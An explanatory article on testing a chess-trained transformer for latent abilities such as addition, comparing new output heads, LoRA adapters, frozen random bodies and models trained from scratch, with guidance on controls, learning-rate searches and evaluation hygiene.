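# Testing a specialised model for hidden abilities: new output heads, adapters and comparison with training from scratch

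## What does the test compare, and why is it run?

A neural network trained for a single job, such as choosing chess moves, may have abilities that the job doesn't require. To look for them, researchers can give the network a new kind of output, train it on a task outside its domain, and count how many examples it needs. They also train a second network of the same design from scratch on the same examples. If the specialised network needs far fewer of them, something from its first training probably helped, but it is hard to tell whether that was the ability itself.

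Suppose the task is addition and the network is a chess model from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). The paper's models are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, trained on positions from 10 million online games. One version learned to name the move that Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, rates best. Its input is a string of 77 symbols recording the pieces on the board, the side to move, special rights such as castling, and two move counters. Its output is a list of 1,968 probabilities, one for each move the notation allows. No entry stands for a number, so the model has no way to state a sum.

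A tester now replaces the network's 1,968 outputs with 199 new ones, one for each sum from 0 to 198. The two numbers to be added, each from 0 to 99, go into the two counter fields, while the board stays the same. There are 10,000 possible questions. The tester sets aside 2,000 for evaluation, trains the network on some of the rest, and does the same with a fresh copy that has never been trained on chess. This imaginary experiment has the same parts as the real ones.

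The *body* is the part of the network that turns an input into internal features. The *head* is the last layer, which turns those features into outputs. The largest model that Ruoss and colleagues trained has about 270 million adjustable weights, and its head takes 1,024 features as input. A head for 199 sums would need about 204,000 weights, less than a thousandth of the total. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the same division in AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program. Its "torso" of 20 layers feeds two heads, one for moves and one for the expected result of the game, so a single body can support quite different outputs.

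Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps so that right answers become more probable. *Pretraining* is the long first round, here on chess, and *fine-tuning* is the later round on the new task. During fine-tuning, the tester may train every weight or *freeze* the body, which means leaving its weights as they are and training only the head or a small set of added weights (an *adapter*). The fresh model has no pretraining to preserve, so all its weights are trained, starting from arbitrary numbers (*random initialisation*). A fresh model is the most obvious comparison, but a careful test needs others too.

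The result is a pair of *learning curves*, which plot the score on the unseen questions against the number of training examples. In an invented example, the chess-trained network gets 90 per cent of the unseen sums right after 300 training examples, and the fresh one needs 3,000. The fresh network therefore needs ten times as many examples to reach that score, but the ratio may well be different at another score.

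The early part of either curve can be misleading. The new head starts out random in both networks, and both have to learn the format of the answers before they can learn to give correct ones. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish learning the format, which is quick, from learning the capability itself. A network can also improve its predictions of sums without doing any addition, by learning that middling totals are much more common than extreme ones.

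### Why a missing answer proves little

Before the tester changes the head, the chess model scores zero at addition whether or not it can add. Even a network that adds perfectly in its middle layers would respond to 17 and 25 with a chess move. Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent capability and an absent one can look the same in language models if we compare only what the models do. A better prompt might reveal the ability in a language model, which can at least write "42", but no prompt can make the chess model output a number.

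Using less familiar inputs does not solve the problem. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess transformer with 270 million weights and tested it on situations very unlike its training data, including Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The model kept choosing valid moves, which is good evidence that it had learned the rules rather than merely recalling games. However, every answer in such a test is still a move, so the results can show how far the model's chess ability extends but not whether it can do anything else.

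### Three explanations of fast learning

Once the head has changed and the chess-trained network has learned quickly, there are three explanations to choose between.

The ability may have been *latent*, meaning that the body already computed it and fine-tuning only had to connect it to the output. A plausible example is material balance in chess, the difference in material between the two sides. McGrath and colleagues took AlphaZero's internal activations at many stages of training and fitted linear formulas to predict human chess concepts from them. They could recover the number of pieces on each side at any stage, even from the raw input. Material balance became predictable only after training, and more so in the deeper layers. AlphaZero has no output for material balance, but a new head could probably extract it from the activations.

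McGrath and colleagues discuss the limits of this evidence. They score each formula from 0 (no better than guessing the average) to 1 (perfect prediction), and they see no clear threshold above which a concept is definitely present. A good score may also come from another quantity that correlates with the concept. They fitted the formulas for such numerical concepts on 100,000 positions each, so the result suggests that the information is there in a simple form, but not that a head could learn to report it from a handful of examples.

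On the second explanation, the body held *reusable features*, which help with the new task but are not the ability to do it. Addition may be an example. In chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and one of the two counters in the input tracks this. A network that has learned to use that counter may represent 48 as close to 50 and far from 3. Representing the size of numbers this way would help the network learn to add, but it is not the same as being able to add.

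Features learned in one domain can be useful in a very different one. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) started its chess model from the weights of GPT-2 medium, a language model, and trained only the embeddings (the layer that translates input symbols into numbers) from scratch. The paper acknowledges that the usefulness of language weights for chess may seem surprising, and points to similar transfers in other domains. The model then trained for 2 million steps on human games, so it would be odd to describe the result as a chess player that was already hidden in GPT-2. The choice of starting weights also doesn't show how much training they saved.

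The third explanation is that fine-tuning *taught* the capability, mainly through the new examples. Suppose the tester gives each of the 64 squares a secret code number and asks for the code of the square where the white king stands. No chess game contains the code. But 64 example positions, one with the king on each square, are enough to reveal all of it, and a network that has learned from them could answer for any position. Learning can therefore be fast simply because the examples leave little to guess. The chess-trained network would probably still beat the fresh one, since it has less to learn about finding kings. Fine-tuning would then be teaching the code while reusing an existing ability to find the king, and many real results are probably similar mixtures.

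Much of the literature sorts the effects of training into two categories. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) asks whether later training mainly makes behaviours the model could already reach more likely, or widens the set it can reach. On this account, the training method does not determine which happens, because imitating good demonstrations can teach the model something new and training by reward can merely amplify what was there. Donoway and colleagues similarly distinguish eliciting from teaching, and define the difference in bits of information. A two-way split is awkward for the present test because reusable features fit neither category, yet can produce a gap between learning curves.

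The tenfold gap on sums has three possible explanations. The body may already add up piece values, and fine-tuning may have found a way to feed the counters into that computation. The body may have had only a usable representation of numbers. Or the examples may have taught addition from nothing, and the pretrained weights were just an easier starting point for training than random ones. The central question is how large the gap must be, and against which comparisons, to favour the first explanation, a latent ability, over the other two.

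### Why evaluators care

A developer who builds a system for games or weather may not think to ask whether it is picking up abilities of wider use, and ordinary tests of the system will not check for them. In the European Union such abilities can matter legally, because the AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. The guidelines' criteria for these models are more than 10²³ arithmetic operations in training and the ability to generate language, images or video. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a model above that threshold that specialises in, for example, gaming or weather forecasting is not general-purpose if it lacks broad capabilities. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model below the threshold may still be general-purpose if it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide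 range of tasks. That wording does not make clear how to treat an ability that appears only after someone fits a new head.

The other concern, which Donoway and colleagues note, is that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability with very little data and computing, whereas a capability that has to be taught sets a higher and more predictable barrier. *Bits That Count*, which reports experiments on language models, finds that the information required differs by orders of magnitude. In some cases a single example brought out much of a model's best performance. If a dangerous ability is latent, a safety evaluation that checks only the model's ordinary outputs will make the model look safer than it is. The person who brings the ability out would also fall outside the EU's rules on modified models. According to the European Commission, someone who fine-tunes another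 company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, and training on a few hundred examples uses far less.

### Fewer examples, fewer steps, better final scores

"It learned faster" can mean at least three things. *Data efficiency* is about how many different examples a network needs to reach a given score. *Compute efficiency* is about how much training it needs, which can be measured in steps (single adjustments of the weights) when the networks and the batches of examples are the same size. *Final accuracy* is the score at which the network stops improving. A network may go over the same 300 sums thousands of times, which takes little data but a lot of computing. Two networks may also end up equally accurate even though one needed ten times as many examples.

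*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared transformers trained first on English text and then on Python code with transformers of the same size trained only on Python. It scored the models by loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what actually comes next, rather than by accuracy. When Python was scarce, pretraining on English greatly reduced the amount of it needed. A pretrained model with 40 million weights, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of code, did as well as one trained from scratch would have done with roughly a thousand times more.

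The pretrained models also used computing more efficiently when data was scarce, if the computing spent on pretraining is left out. Leaving it out is fair for someone who picks up an existing model, but misleading for anyone asking how much computing the ability took in total. The advantage shrank as data grew. With around 10 billion characters of Python, both kinds of model could reach a similar best loss for a given amount of computing, though the pretrained ones stayed near that best for more of their training.

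Pretraining could even worsen final performance. Among the smallest models, with about a million weights, those trained from scratch finished better than the pretrained ones when they had more than 100 million characters to train on. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification*, meaning that pretraining had left the weights in a state from which the small models could not fully recover. They did not investigate whether more careful tuning would fix it, and they say that large models may behave differently.

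Studies often report one of these measures and are then used as evidence for another. The number of examples is the best evidence of latent ability among the three, because whatever the examples did not supply must have come from the pretrained weights or the design of the network, and the fresh model has the same design. A saving in steps is weaker evidence, because pretrained weights may only be better scaled for training, in which case the network learns the task in fewer steps but still has to learn all of it. Final accuracy can fail to reveal a latent ability. Given enough sums, the fresh network may learn to add as well as the chess model, and their scores will then be equal even if the chess model could add from the start.

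## What can a new head or an adapter learn by itself?

In the addition test, the tester could train only the 204,000 weights of the new head, all 270 million weights of the network, or something in between. The more that training can change, the weaker a good score is as evidence of what the body could already do. But if training can change very little, the test may miss an ability the body has.

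### From a linear head to full fine-tuning

The weakest option is a *linear head* on a frozen body. If h is the list of features that the body produces, the head is a matrix U with one row of weights for each possible answer. Each answer's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(answer i) = exp(uᵢ·h) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ·h)

The row for answer i is uᵢ, and the sum runs over the answers. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) write the same formula as softmax(Uh). The exponentials don't change which answer scores highest, so a linear head can only read out what is *linearly present* in h, meaning what a weighted sum can extract.

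A linear head can add two numbers by itself if its input h contains the numbers, a and b, as separate entries, along with an entry that is always 1. The head can then give each candidate sum s the score s·a + s·b − s²/2, which is highest when s equals a + b. If the chess-trained network learned addition this way, the tester could conclude that its body represents the sizes of the two numbers, which is a reusable feature, but not that the body adds them. Addition *modulo* 199, where totals start again from zero at 199, would be a better test with a linear head, because no weighted sum of a and b can wrap round.

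A tester can also train a new *input layer*, the part that translates symbols into numbers, and leave everything between it and the head frozen. This is much more powerful, because training can adapt the encoding of the problem to whatever the frozen part computes.

Another option is to train the *normalisation weights*. Many networks rescale their features at each layer to keep them in a steady range, then multiply each feature by one trainable number and add another. Training these numbers can strengthen, shift or switch off features throughout the network, but it cannot make new connections between them. These weights were also trained in the best-known tests of a frozen GPT-2 on non-language tasks.

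*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) does alter connections. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + γBA

where W stays frozen, γ is a fixed scaling factor, and training adjusts only the thin matrices A and B. If W has d rows and d columns, A has r rows and d columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The number r is the *rank*. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 weights. At rank 8, A and B have 6,144 weights each, so LoRA trains 12,288, about 2 per cent as many. The product BA is as large as W, but it can change the layer's output in only eight independent directions. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original.

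Full fine-tuning trains all of the model's weights. It can bring out an ability the model already has or build a new one, and you can't tell which from the final score alone.

### The same parts on a random body

To find out how much a trainable part can do without pretraining, researchers attach it to a body with frozen random weights. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, did this with image networks, training only the normalisation weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with 1.7 million weights reached 69.5 per cent accuracy with 8,300 of them trained. Training all 1.7 million gave 93.3 per cent, and guessing would give 10. A much deeper network reached 82 per cent when only its normalisation weights were trained.

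The position of the trained weights mattered more than their number. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Frankle and colleagues trained only the two million weights in the output layer of a 200-layer random network. The right class was among its top five predictions 2.7 per cent of the time. Training only the normalisation weights, at most about 175,000 of them, raised this to 32 per cent. This worked partly by selecting features. Training pushed the multipliers of between a quarter and a half of the features close to zero, and the network used the random features that remained.

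It may be enough to train only a network's biases, the constants it adds to its internal features. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) kept one set of random weights and learned different biases for each task. This came close to full training on most of seven image tasks. They also prove that learning biases alone can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough, though the proof uses enormous widths and they present it as an existence result.

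Zhong and Andreas ran the experiment on transformers. They started with two-layer networks that had 1,024 features and random weights, and trained only the input layer, the output layer or both. The tasks were addition modulo 199, looking up a value earlier in a list, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether brackets balance.

| Task | Output layer only | Input layer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
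| Modular addition (unseen pairs) | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Looking up a value | 17.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Balancing brackets | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

With only the head trained, the random network got 47.9 per cent of its training pairs right in modular addition and did no better than guessing on new pairs. This is reassuring for anyone who uses a linear head, provided the score comes from unseen questions. The bracket task is less reassuring, because a random body with a trained linear head scored 92.3 per cent. A tester who got the same score from a chess model might easily take it for a sign of latent ability.

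Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random network can already perform these tasks and needs only the right encoding of inputs and outputs. By that standard, nearly any wide transformer has a latent ability to add, so the term no longer distinguishes a chess model from an untrained one. The ability also may not have been entirely in the body. Training the input layer arranged the numbers in a circle, as happens in fully trained networks, and that arrangement is a large part of solving a problem in clock arithmetic. For this test, it seems better to call this a taught capability that used random features.

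The result has two limits. For every task except modular addition, Zhong and Andreas generated new examples for each training step, so the scores measure what the trained layers can learn from plentiful data, not from a few hundred examples. Random bodies also do badly when a task consists of arbitrary facts. When they trained smaller networks to memorise about 262,000 random associations, the fully trained network stored 80.5 per cent of them, or about 2.9 bits per trained weight, while the network with a random body stored 4.5 per cent, or about 0.4 bits per trained weight.

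More recent work clarifies which tasks are easy in this sense. Transformers use *attention* to move information between positions in the input, and two sets of weights, called queries and keys, determine how much each position draws on the others. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze these weights at random values and trained the rest of the network, which still looked up values with 97 per cent accuracy. When they replaced attention with a fixed random mixture of positions that ignores the content of the input, accuracy at looking up values fell to 11 per cent, but the network still got 100 per cent on both modular and ten-digit addition. Most of the weights in these networks were trainable, so the results provide little evidence about small adapters. But they suggest that addition is a poor choice of task for the chess model,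 because a network can learn it even with a fixed random mixture in place of attention.

In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) compared a pretrained body, made of six frozen layers from the middle of the language model Gemma 4 31B, with a random body of six frozen layers of the same width. Each had thin linear layers added for input and output. On binary addition, the Gemma layers got about 21 per cent of the digits wrong and the random layers 38 per cent. On copying, the figures were 18 and about 30 per cent. If guessing gets half the digits wrong, the random body accounts for roughly two-fifths of Gemma's improvement on addition and nearly two-thirds of it on copying. These fractions are rough because the results come from one independent researcher, with two to six runs each. A random body failed at addition here but succeeded completely in Zhong and Andreas's experiment. The two set-ups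 differed in several ways, including the input layer, so a tester has to measure the random-body score with the same trainable parts rather than take it from another study.

### What a low-rank adapter could build in principle

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, ask what rank LoRA needs to turn one network into another. For simple fully connected networks of equal width, their answer is

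rank ≥ width × (depth of target ÷ depth of frozen network)

A frozen network 768 features wide and 12 layers deep can therefore become any three-layer network of that width with adapters of rank 192, or any one-layer network with adapters of rank 64. This holds with probability 1 even if the frozen weights are random. Retraining only the final layers can achieve much less. Even if the tester retrains every layer of a random network except the first, the result cannot exactly match a one-layer target.

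For transformers, an adapter with a rank of half the model's width can reach any target of the same size. At width 768 that means rank 384, where A and B together have 589,824 weights, as many as the matrix they modify. So the theorem does not imply that a rank-8 adapter can turn a chess model into an arbitrary transformer. By the theorem, rank is a rough measure of how much an adapter could build, and a lower rank is enough when the frozen model is already close to the target. In Zeng and Lee's small experiments, pretraining on the target task lowered the rank at which the error came close to zero. A tester could raise the rank step by step on the pretrained body and on a random one, and note the rank at which each begins to succeed.

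Zeng and Lee prove that suitable adapters exist, but they don't prove that training will find them. Their theorem also covers only adapted networks with new biases, and transformers without the skip connections that real ones have. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) points out that the result is about capacity and does not establish how many examples an adapter needs.

Even if an adapter is large enough to implement addition, 300 examples may not be enough for it to learn addition. If it succeeds on the chess body but fails on a random body when trained on the same 300 examples, we can credit the chess body with some of the success, despite the adapter's size. With 100,000 examples, success on the chess body without the random-body comparison would be much weaker evidence, because the adapter could have learned addition from the examples.

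The problem remains even if every weight is frozen. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make an entirely random transformer reproduce a kernel estimator. This method answers a new question with a weighted average of known answers, giving more weight to answers to similar questions. The content of the answers therefore comes from the examples in the prompt, although no training takes place.

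### When an adapter makes the body look worse

A failed test can be as misleading as a successful one. *AdapterTune* (2026) compared head-only training, low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning on 15 combinations of image dataset and pretrained vision transformer. Adapters beat head-only training every time, by 14.7 percentage points on average and by 50.8 for one small model on photographs of house numbers. A tester who trained only a linear head would have concluded that this model had few features useful for the task. The head's failure clearly doesn't settle whether the model already had the ability, and neither does the adapter's success, since the adapter may have built new features as well as used old ones.

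Adapters can also fall short of full fine-tuning. In *Fast and Low-Cost Genomic Foundation Models via Outlier Removal*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested two models trained on DNA, using a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. DNABERT-2 scored 50.91 with LoRA and 59.11 with full fine-tuning. A version of the Nucleotide Transformer with 500 million weights scored 52.66 with LoRA and 56.05 with full fine-tuning. The LoRA adapters for DNABERT-2 had rank 128. At that rank, an adapter for a 768-by-768 matrix has a third as many weights as the matrix itself, so a shortage of trainable weights is not an obvious explanation for the lower score.

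Luo and colleagues blame *outliers*, a few extremely large values inside the network that interfere with low-rank changes. When they trained a similar model with an attention mechanism designed to prevent outliers, LoRA scored 57.27 and full fine-tuning 59.73. They were promoting that mechanism, and their baseline was their own retrained DNABERT-2, which scored 59.11 after full fine-tuning, against 66.11 for the official one. Still, the comparison suggests that two bodies may be almost equally good under full fine-tuning and differ by six points under LoRA only because one is easier to adapt, which would be a problem for the test.

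Other studies find no such deficit. *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines on Llama and Qwen language models, finds that LoRA can match full fine-tuning in both final performance and the number of examples it needs. The adapters should cover all the layers, because adapting only the attention matrices did worse even with the same number of trained weights. The *learning rate*, which sets the size of each training step, also has to be about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. Large batches sometimes reduced LoRA's performance more than that of full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help.

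A tester who uses the same learning rate for both methods will therefore probably underrate the adapter. *AdapterTune* used one training recipe for everything, which may also have skewed its comparison, though perhaps against full fine-tuning. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), full fine-tuning scored 84.63 per cent and LoRA 82.57 over 15 runs of each method on classifying unsafe prompts. But LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its preset learning rate than at the best rate tried, which is more than the difference between the two methods. For full fine-tuning, the preset rate lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

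LoRA also has no single correct learning rate. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) shows that the best rate can change with the rank and with how A and B are initialised. In one common set-up, it falls as the rank rises. Thinking Machines found it nearly constant across ranks, but they divided the adapter's contribution by its rank, which largely cancels the effect. A comparison of ranks therefore needs either a learning-rate search at each rank or a scaling rule that makes the search unnecessary.

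When the learning rate is right, the remaining constraint is how much the adapter can store. In Thinking Machines' experiments, LoRA followed the same learning curve as full fine-tuning until the data exceeded its capacity, and then learned more slowly. Adapters with low ranks reached this point first. *Bits That Count* reports that the amount of information a model takes in during training can be used to predict when LoRA will fall behind. The largest datasets are the most likely to exceed an adapter's capacity, and *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on up to 20 billion tokens (pieces of text). A test for latent ability normally uses far less data, so even a low rank may be enough. Some experiments on language models train only 10 to 100 weights.

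Results on images are similar, though somewhat uncertain. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), adapters with 0.26 per cent as many weights as a large vision transformer performed about as well as full fine-tuning, and ranks above 4 brought no benefit. An earlier analysis with one run per setting had suggested that this was true only of larger models, but that pattern disappeared with three runs. Three runs is still a small number, and the measured difference for the large model was 0.018 with an uncertainty of 0.060, so there could be a real gap in either direction.

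LoRA may not match full fine-tuning on tasks far from the original domain. Most of the evidence that it does comes from language models on language tasks. In *AdapterTune*, full fine-tuning kept a lead of 1.2 to 4.6 points in four cases where the new images differed most from those in pretraining, and addition is much further from a chess model's original domain. If LoRA fails on such a task, the tester should try full fine-tuning before concluding that the body is no use for it.

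### How a new head can damage the body

Full fine-tuning has its own weakness, which arises because the new head starts with random weights (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022, *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*).

At each training step, the features change in response to the error in the output. With a softmax head, the gradient that reaches the features is Uᵀ(p − y), where U is the head's matrix, p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is the correct answer, written as a 1 in the right place and 0 everywhere else. While U is random, the gradient pushes the features in directions that depend more on the head's starting values than on the task, so good features change to suit a bad head. The damage is greatest for inputs unlike the training examples, because training adjusts the features and the head to each other only on those examples,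 while the features of other inputs change in different ways and no longer fit the head.

In a test for latent ability, this mainly lowers the pretrained network's score, because a fresh network has no good features to lose. The gap between the two learning curves would then be too small. LoRA only partly prevents this. The adapter contributes nothing at the start, but the same random head affects its weight updates from the first step.

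Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train the head first, with the body frozen, and then train both together. By the second stage the head already makes reasonable use of the existing features, and the remaining errors change the body in more useful ways. Both stages can use the same examples, so the remedy requires extra training steps but no extra data. The first stage also produces a linear-head score, which the tester can record before changing the body.

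## Which models should the pretrained one be compared with, and how?

In the invented example, the chess-trained network needed a tenth as many sums as a fresh one. It may have learned something about adding from chess, but it also started with weights of a workable size and had already been trained to read strings of 77 symbols. To separate the effects of these other advantages from the effect of the ability, the tester trains several other models that each have some of the advantages but not the ability.

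### What each comparison removes

The *fresh model*, trained from random weights, shows how much the architecture can learn from the examples alone. If the fully fine-tuned chess network does better, its pretrained weights contributed something, though the comparison doesn't show what.

A *frozen random model*, with the same trainable head or adapter as the frozen chess network, shows what those parts and the architecture can do without pretraining. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, ran this comparison on six models pretrained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Three of the six scored higher at classifying sleep stages with random weights than with pretrained ones. One set of random weights is not enough, because two independent draws of the same random model differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 in one case,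 on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

Pretraining changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement. To isolate the effect of size, the tester measures the mean and variance of each weight matrix in the chess network, then fills the matching matrix in a new network with random weights that have the same mean and variance. If this network learns faster than an ordinary fresh one, the size of its starting weights is the reason. A stricter version shuffles the chess network's own weights within each matrix, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement. Jeon and colleagues used their software's default random weights. So did Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) in *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, which found a modest average advantage for pretraining. A difference in weight size could therefore explain part of the gaps in both studies.

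An *unrelated-pretraining control* is a model first trained at length on data that cannot teach the tested capability, then fine-tuned in the same way as the pretrained model. Comparing the two accounts for the general benefit of pretraining, which may be considerable. For the chess network, a reasonable control is a transformer of the same design that has learned to copy random strings of 77 chess symbols. It learns to handle the symbols and length of the input, but copying doesn't require any representation of quantity. Ordinary chess data would be unsuitable because piece values and move counters could lead a network to learn about numbers.

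The *best small specialist* is whatever method does best on the task without pretraining, and its score shows how easy the task is. Jeon and colleagues used a simple linear classifier on band power, the strength of the signal in five frequency ranges, and it beat all six frozen pretrained models at recognising emotions. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) could consistently train simple supervised models that matched or outperformed the latest pretrained ones in genomics, satellite imaging and time series.

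For addition, a suitable specialist is a regression that learns one number for each digit in each place and adds them up. With four places and ten digits, it has 37 independent unknowns, so it can get all 10,000 sums right from 37 well-chosen examples, even without being given the digits' values. The chess network's 300 examples look less impressive by comparison. They contain more than enough information for a learner with the right assumptions to learn addition, although the fresh network's results show that a transformer doesn't start with those assumptions.

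The last comparison is a *positive control*, a general-purpose model known to have the ability. It gets the same new head and the same sums. If it learns no faster than an untrained network with the same architecture, the test cannot detect addition even in a model that can do it. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned the language model GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, and it got 99.74 per cent of unseen sums right. It trained on 80 per cent of all the pairs, about 54,000 sums, so a tester would still have to measure how well it does after training on only 30 or 300.

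GPT-2-XL may not be a safe positive control. Zhou and colleagues found that a randomly initialised model added less accurately, but added perfectly once they gave it a pretrained input layer. Much of the benefit of pretraining apparently came from a good representation of numbers, which is a reusable feature. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, also found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were poor at arithmetic before fine-tuning, though they learned some of it from few examples. A language model that adds correctly when simply asked to is a better positive control.

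### Reading the results for the chess network

Suppose the tester has fine-tuned all the networks on the same 300 sums. In the table, two networks "match" if the difference between them is no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

| Result | Most natural reading |
|---|---|
| Positive control matches its own fresh version | The test is too insensitive to find a latent ability in any model |
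| Chess network scores below the fresh one | Chess training made the weights hard to retrain, or the tester tuned them badly |
| Chess network matches the fresh one | There is no sign that the chess weights help |
| Chess network beats the fresh one but matches random weights of the same scale | The chess weights are a better size for training |
| Chess network beats those random weights but matches the unrelated-pretraining control | Long training on almost anything would have helped as much |
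| Chess network beats all of these but is far below the positive control | Chess taught it something useful for sums, probably reusable features |
| Chess network beats all of these and matches the positive control | A latent ability is plausible |

Even in the last row, if the regression also reaches the same score with 300 sums, both the chess network and the positive control may simply have learned addition from the examples. The tester should then look for a difference with 30 sums, where the regression doesn't have enough information.

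Comparing the frozen models helps to explain a gap between the fine-tuned ones. If the frozen chess body does better than a frozen random body, its features are more useful for sums than random features are. If the two match but the fine-tuned chess network still does better than the fresh one, the chess weights are a good starting point for learning, but the head cannot compute the answer from the frozen chess features.

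A pretrained body can also do at least as well as a random one when both are frozen, but worse when both are fully trained. Jeon and colleagues found this with LUNA, one of their EEG models, on recordings of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The frozen pretrained body was no worse than the random one, but after full fine-tuning the pretrained model scored 0.290 below the model trained from scratch. A badly chosen learning rate was an obvious possible cause, so they repeated the comparison at three shared rates, and the pretrained model lost every time. Comparing such models only after full fine-tuning would miss anything useful in the pretrained features.

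### Preparing the examples

The tester first sets aside the 2,000 test questions and a smaller validation set. The sums 17 + 25 and 25 + 17 should go into the same set, because a network could otherwise answer one by remembering the other. Graemer and Di Caprio (2026) took a similar precaution in *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*. They cut pictures of single cells out of larger microscope images and kept all the cells from each image in the same set.

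The tester draws *nested* training sets of, say, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 sums from the remaining questions, so that each set contains all the smaller ones. If the sets were unrelated, an unlucky draw of 300 could make a network look worse than it did with 100. Every model gets the same sets. The tester should repeat the procedure with new draws, especially for the smallest set. Only 100 of the 10,000 questions add two single-digit numbers, so a random set of 30 will contain none of them about three times in four. Lee and colleagues found that balancing the number of digits and of carries in the training data made small transformers more accurate.

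The comparison needs several training-set sizes because the gap between pretrained and fresh models can change a lot from one size to another. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and fresh versions of ten EEG models at six sizes, from 2 per cent of the training data to all of it. The average advantage of pretraining grew from 0.4 points to 8.2 as the data increased. If the pretrained models already had the abilities and needed only a few examples to reveal them, one would expect the advantage to shrink instead. In arithmetic, Lee and colleagues saw accuracy jump from 0 to 100 per cent over a fairly narrow range of training-set sizes, so it's worth adding more sizes around the jump once the tester knows roughly where it is.

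Test questions may also have leaked into pretraining. Chen and colleagues excluded from their overall comparisons any result where a model's pretraining data overlapped with the test dataset. Most of the models Jeon and colleagues compared had trained on recordings from the same hospital as two of the five original benchmarks. They could not rule out an overlap, and added tasks from other sources. Chess games contain no written sums, so leakage is mainly a concern for the positive control, which was probably trained on many of the test questions and their answers. Its score at 30 examples may therefore be too high a standard for the chess network.

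The chess network has the reverse problem with some questions. One input counter gives the current move number. The other, for the fifty-move rule, counts moves by either side, so it can never be much more than twice the first. About a quarter of the 10,000 questions therefore pair numbers that no game could produce. The tester should score these separately, because the chess features may be unreliable on them.

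### Tuning, stopping and repeating

Each model needs its own search for a learning rate. A high rate can ruin pretrained weights, but a model starting from random weights usually needs one to make progress. Jeon and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for the models trained from scratch, arguing that a shared rate under-trains them and makes pretraining look better than it is. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) likewise found that image networks trained from scratch generally did best with higher rates and a stronger penalty on large weights.

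*EMG-FM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models of the electrical signals in muscles, trains pretrained and freshly initialised versions at the same learning rate to compare starting weights under one standard recipe, rather than to find the best each model can do. That is a legitimate aim, but the resulting gap may be too large for a test of latent ability. *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) repeated an experiment on GPT-2 and found that using a single rate can even reverse the ranking of two methods.

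The search should try the same number of rates for every model, over a range wide enough that the best rate is not at the edge. The tester also has to repeat it for each training-set size, or at least for the smallest and largest. This is tedious, but tuning can affect scores more than pretraining does. When Jeon and colleagues tuned the rate for each model, scores rose by 0.031 on average and by 0.148 in one case, which is more than nearly all the pretraining gains they measured.

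The tester uses the validation questions to choose the learning rate and decide when to stop training. These questions are labelled examples too, so a tester who reports learning from 30 sums should add that another 500 guided these choices. The tester must not use the test questions to make any choice, including which layer to attach the head to. Jeon and colleagues compared selecting layers on test scores with selecting them on validation scores. Selecting on test scores raised the best layer's result by 0.034 on average, and in 9 of 36 cases it produced an apparent advantage for a middle layer that disappeared when they used validation scores.

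Stopping as soon as the validation score levels off can be unfair to the fresh network. As Zhong and Andreas note, large models trained on modular addition typically spend a long time memorising the training pairs before they suddenly begin to answer new ones. A tester who stops while the score is still flat will record a failure. It is safer to train every model for a long fixed time, save copies along the way, and keep the one with the best validation score.

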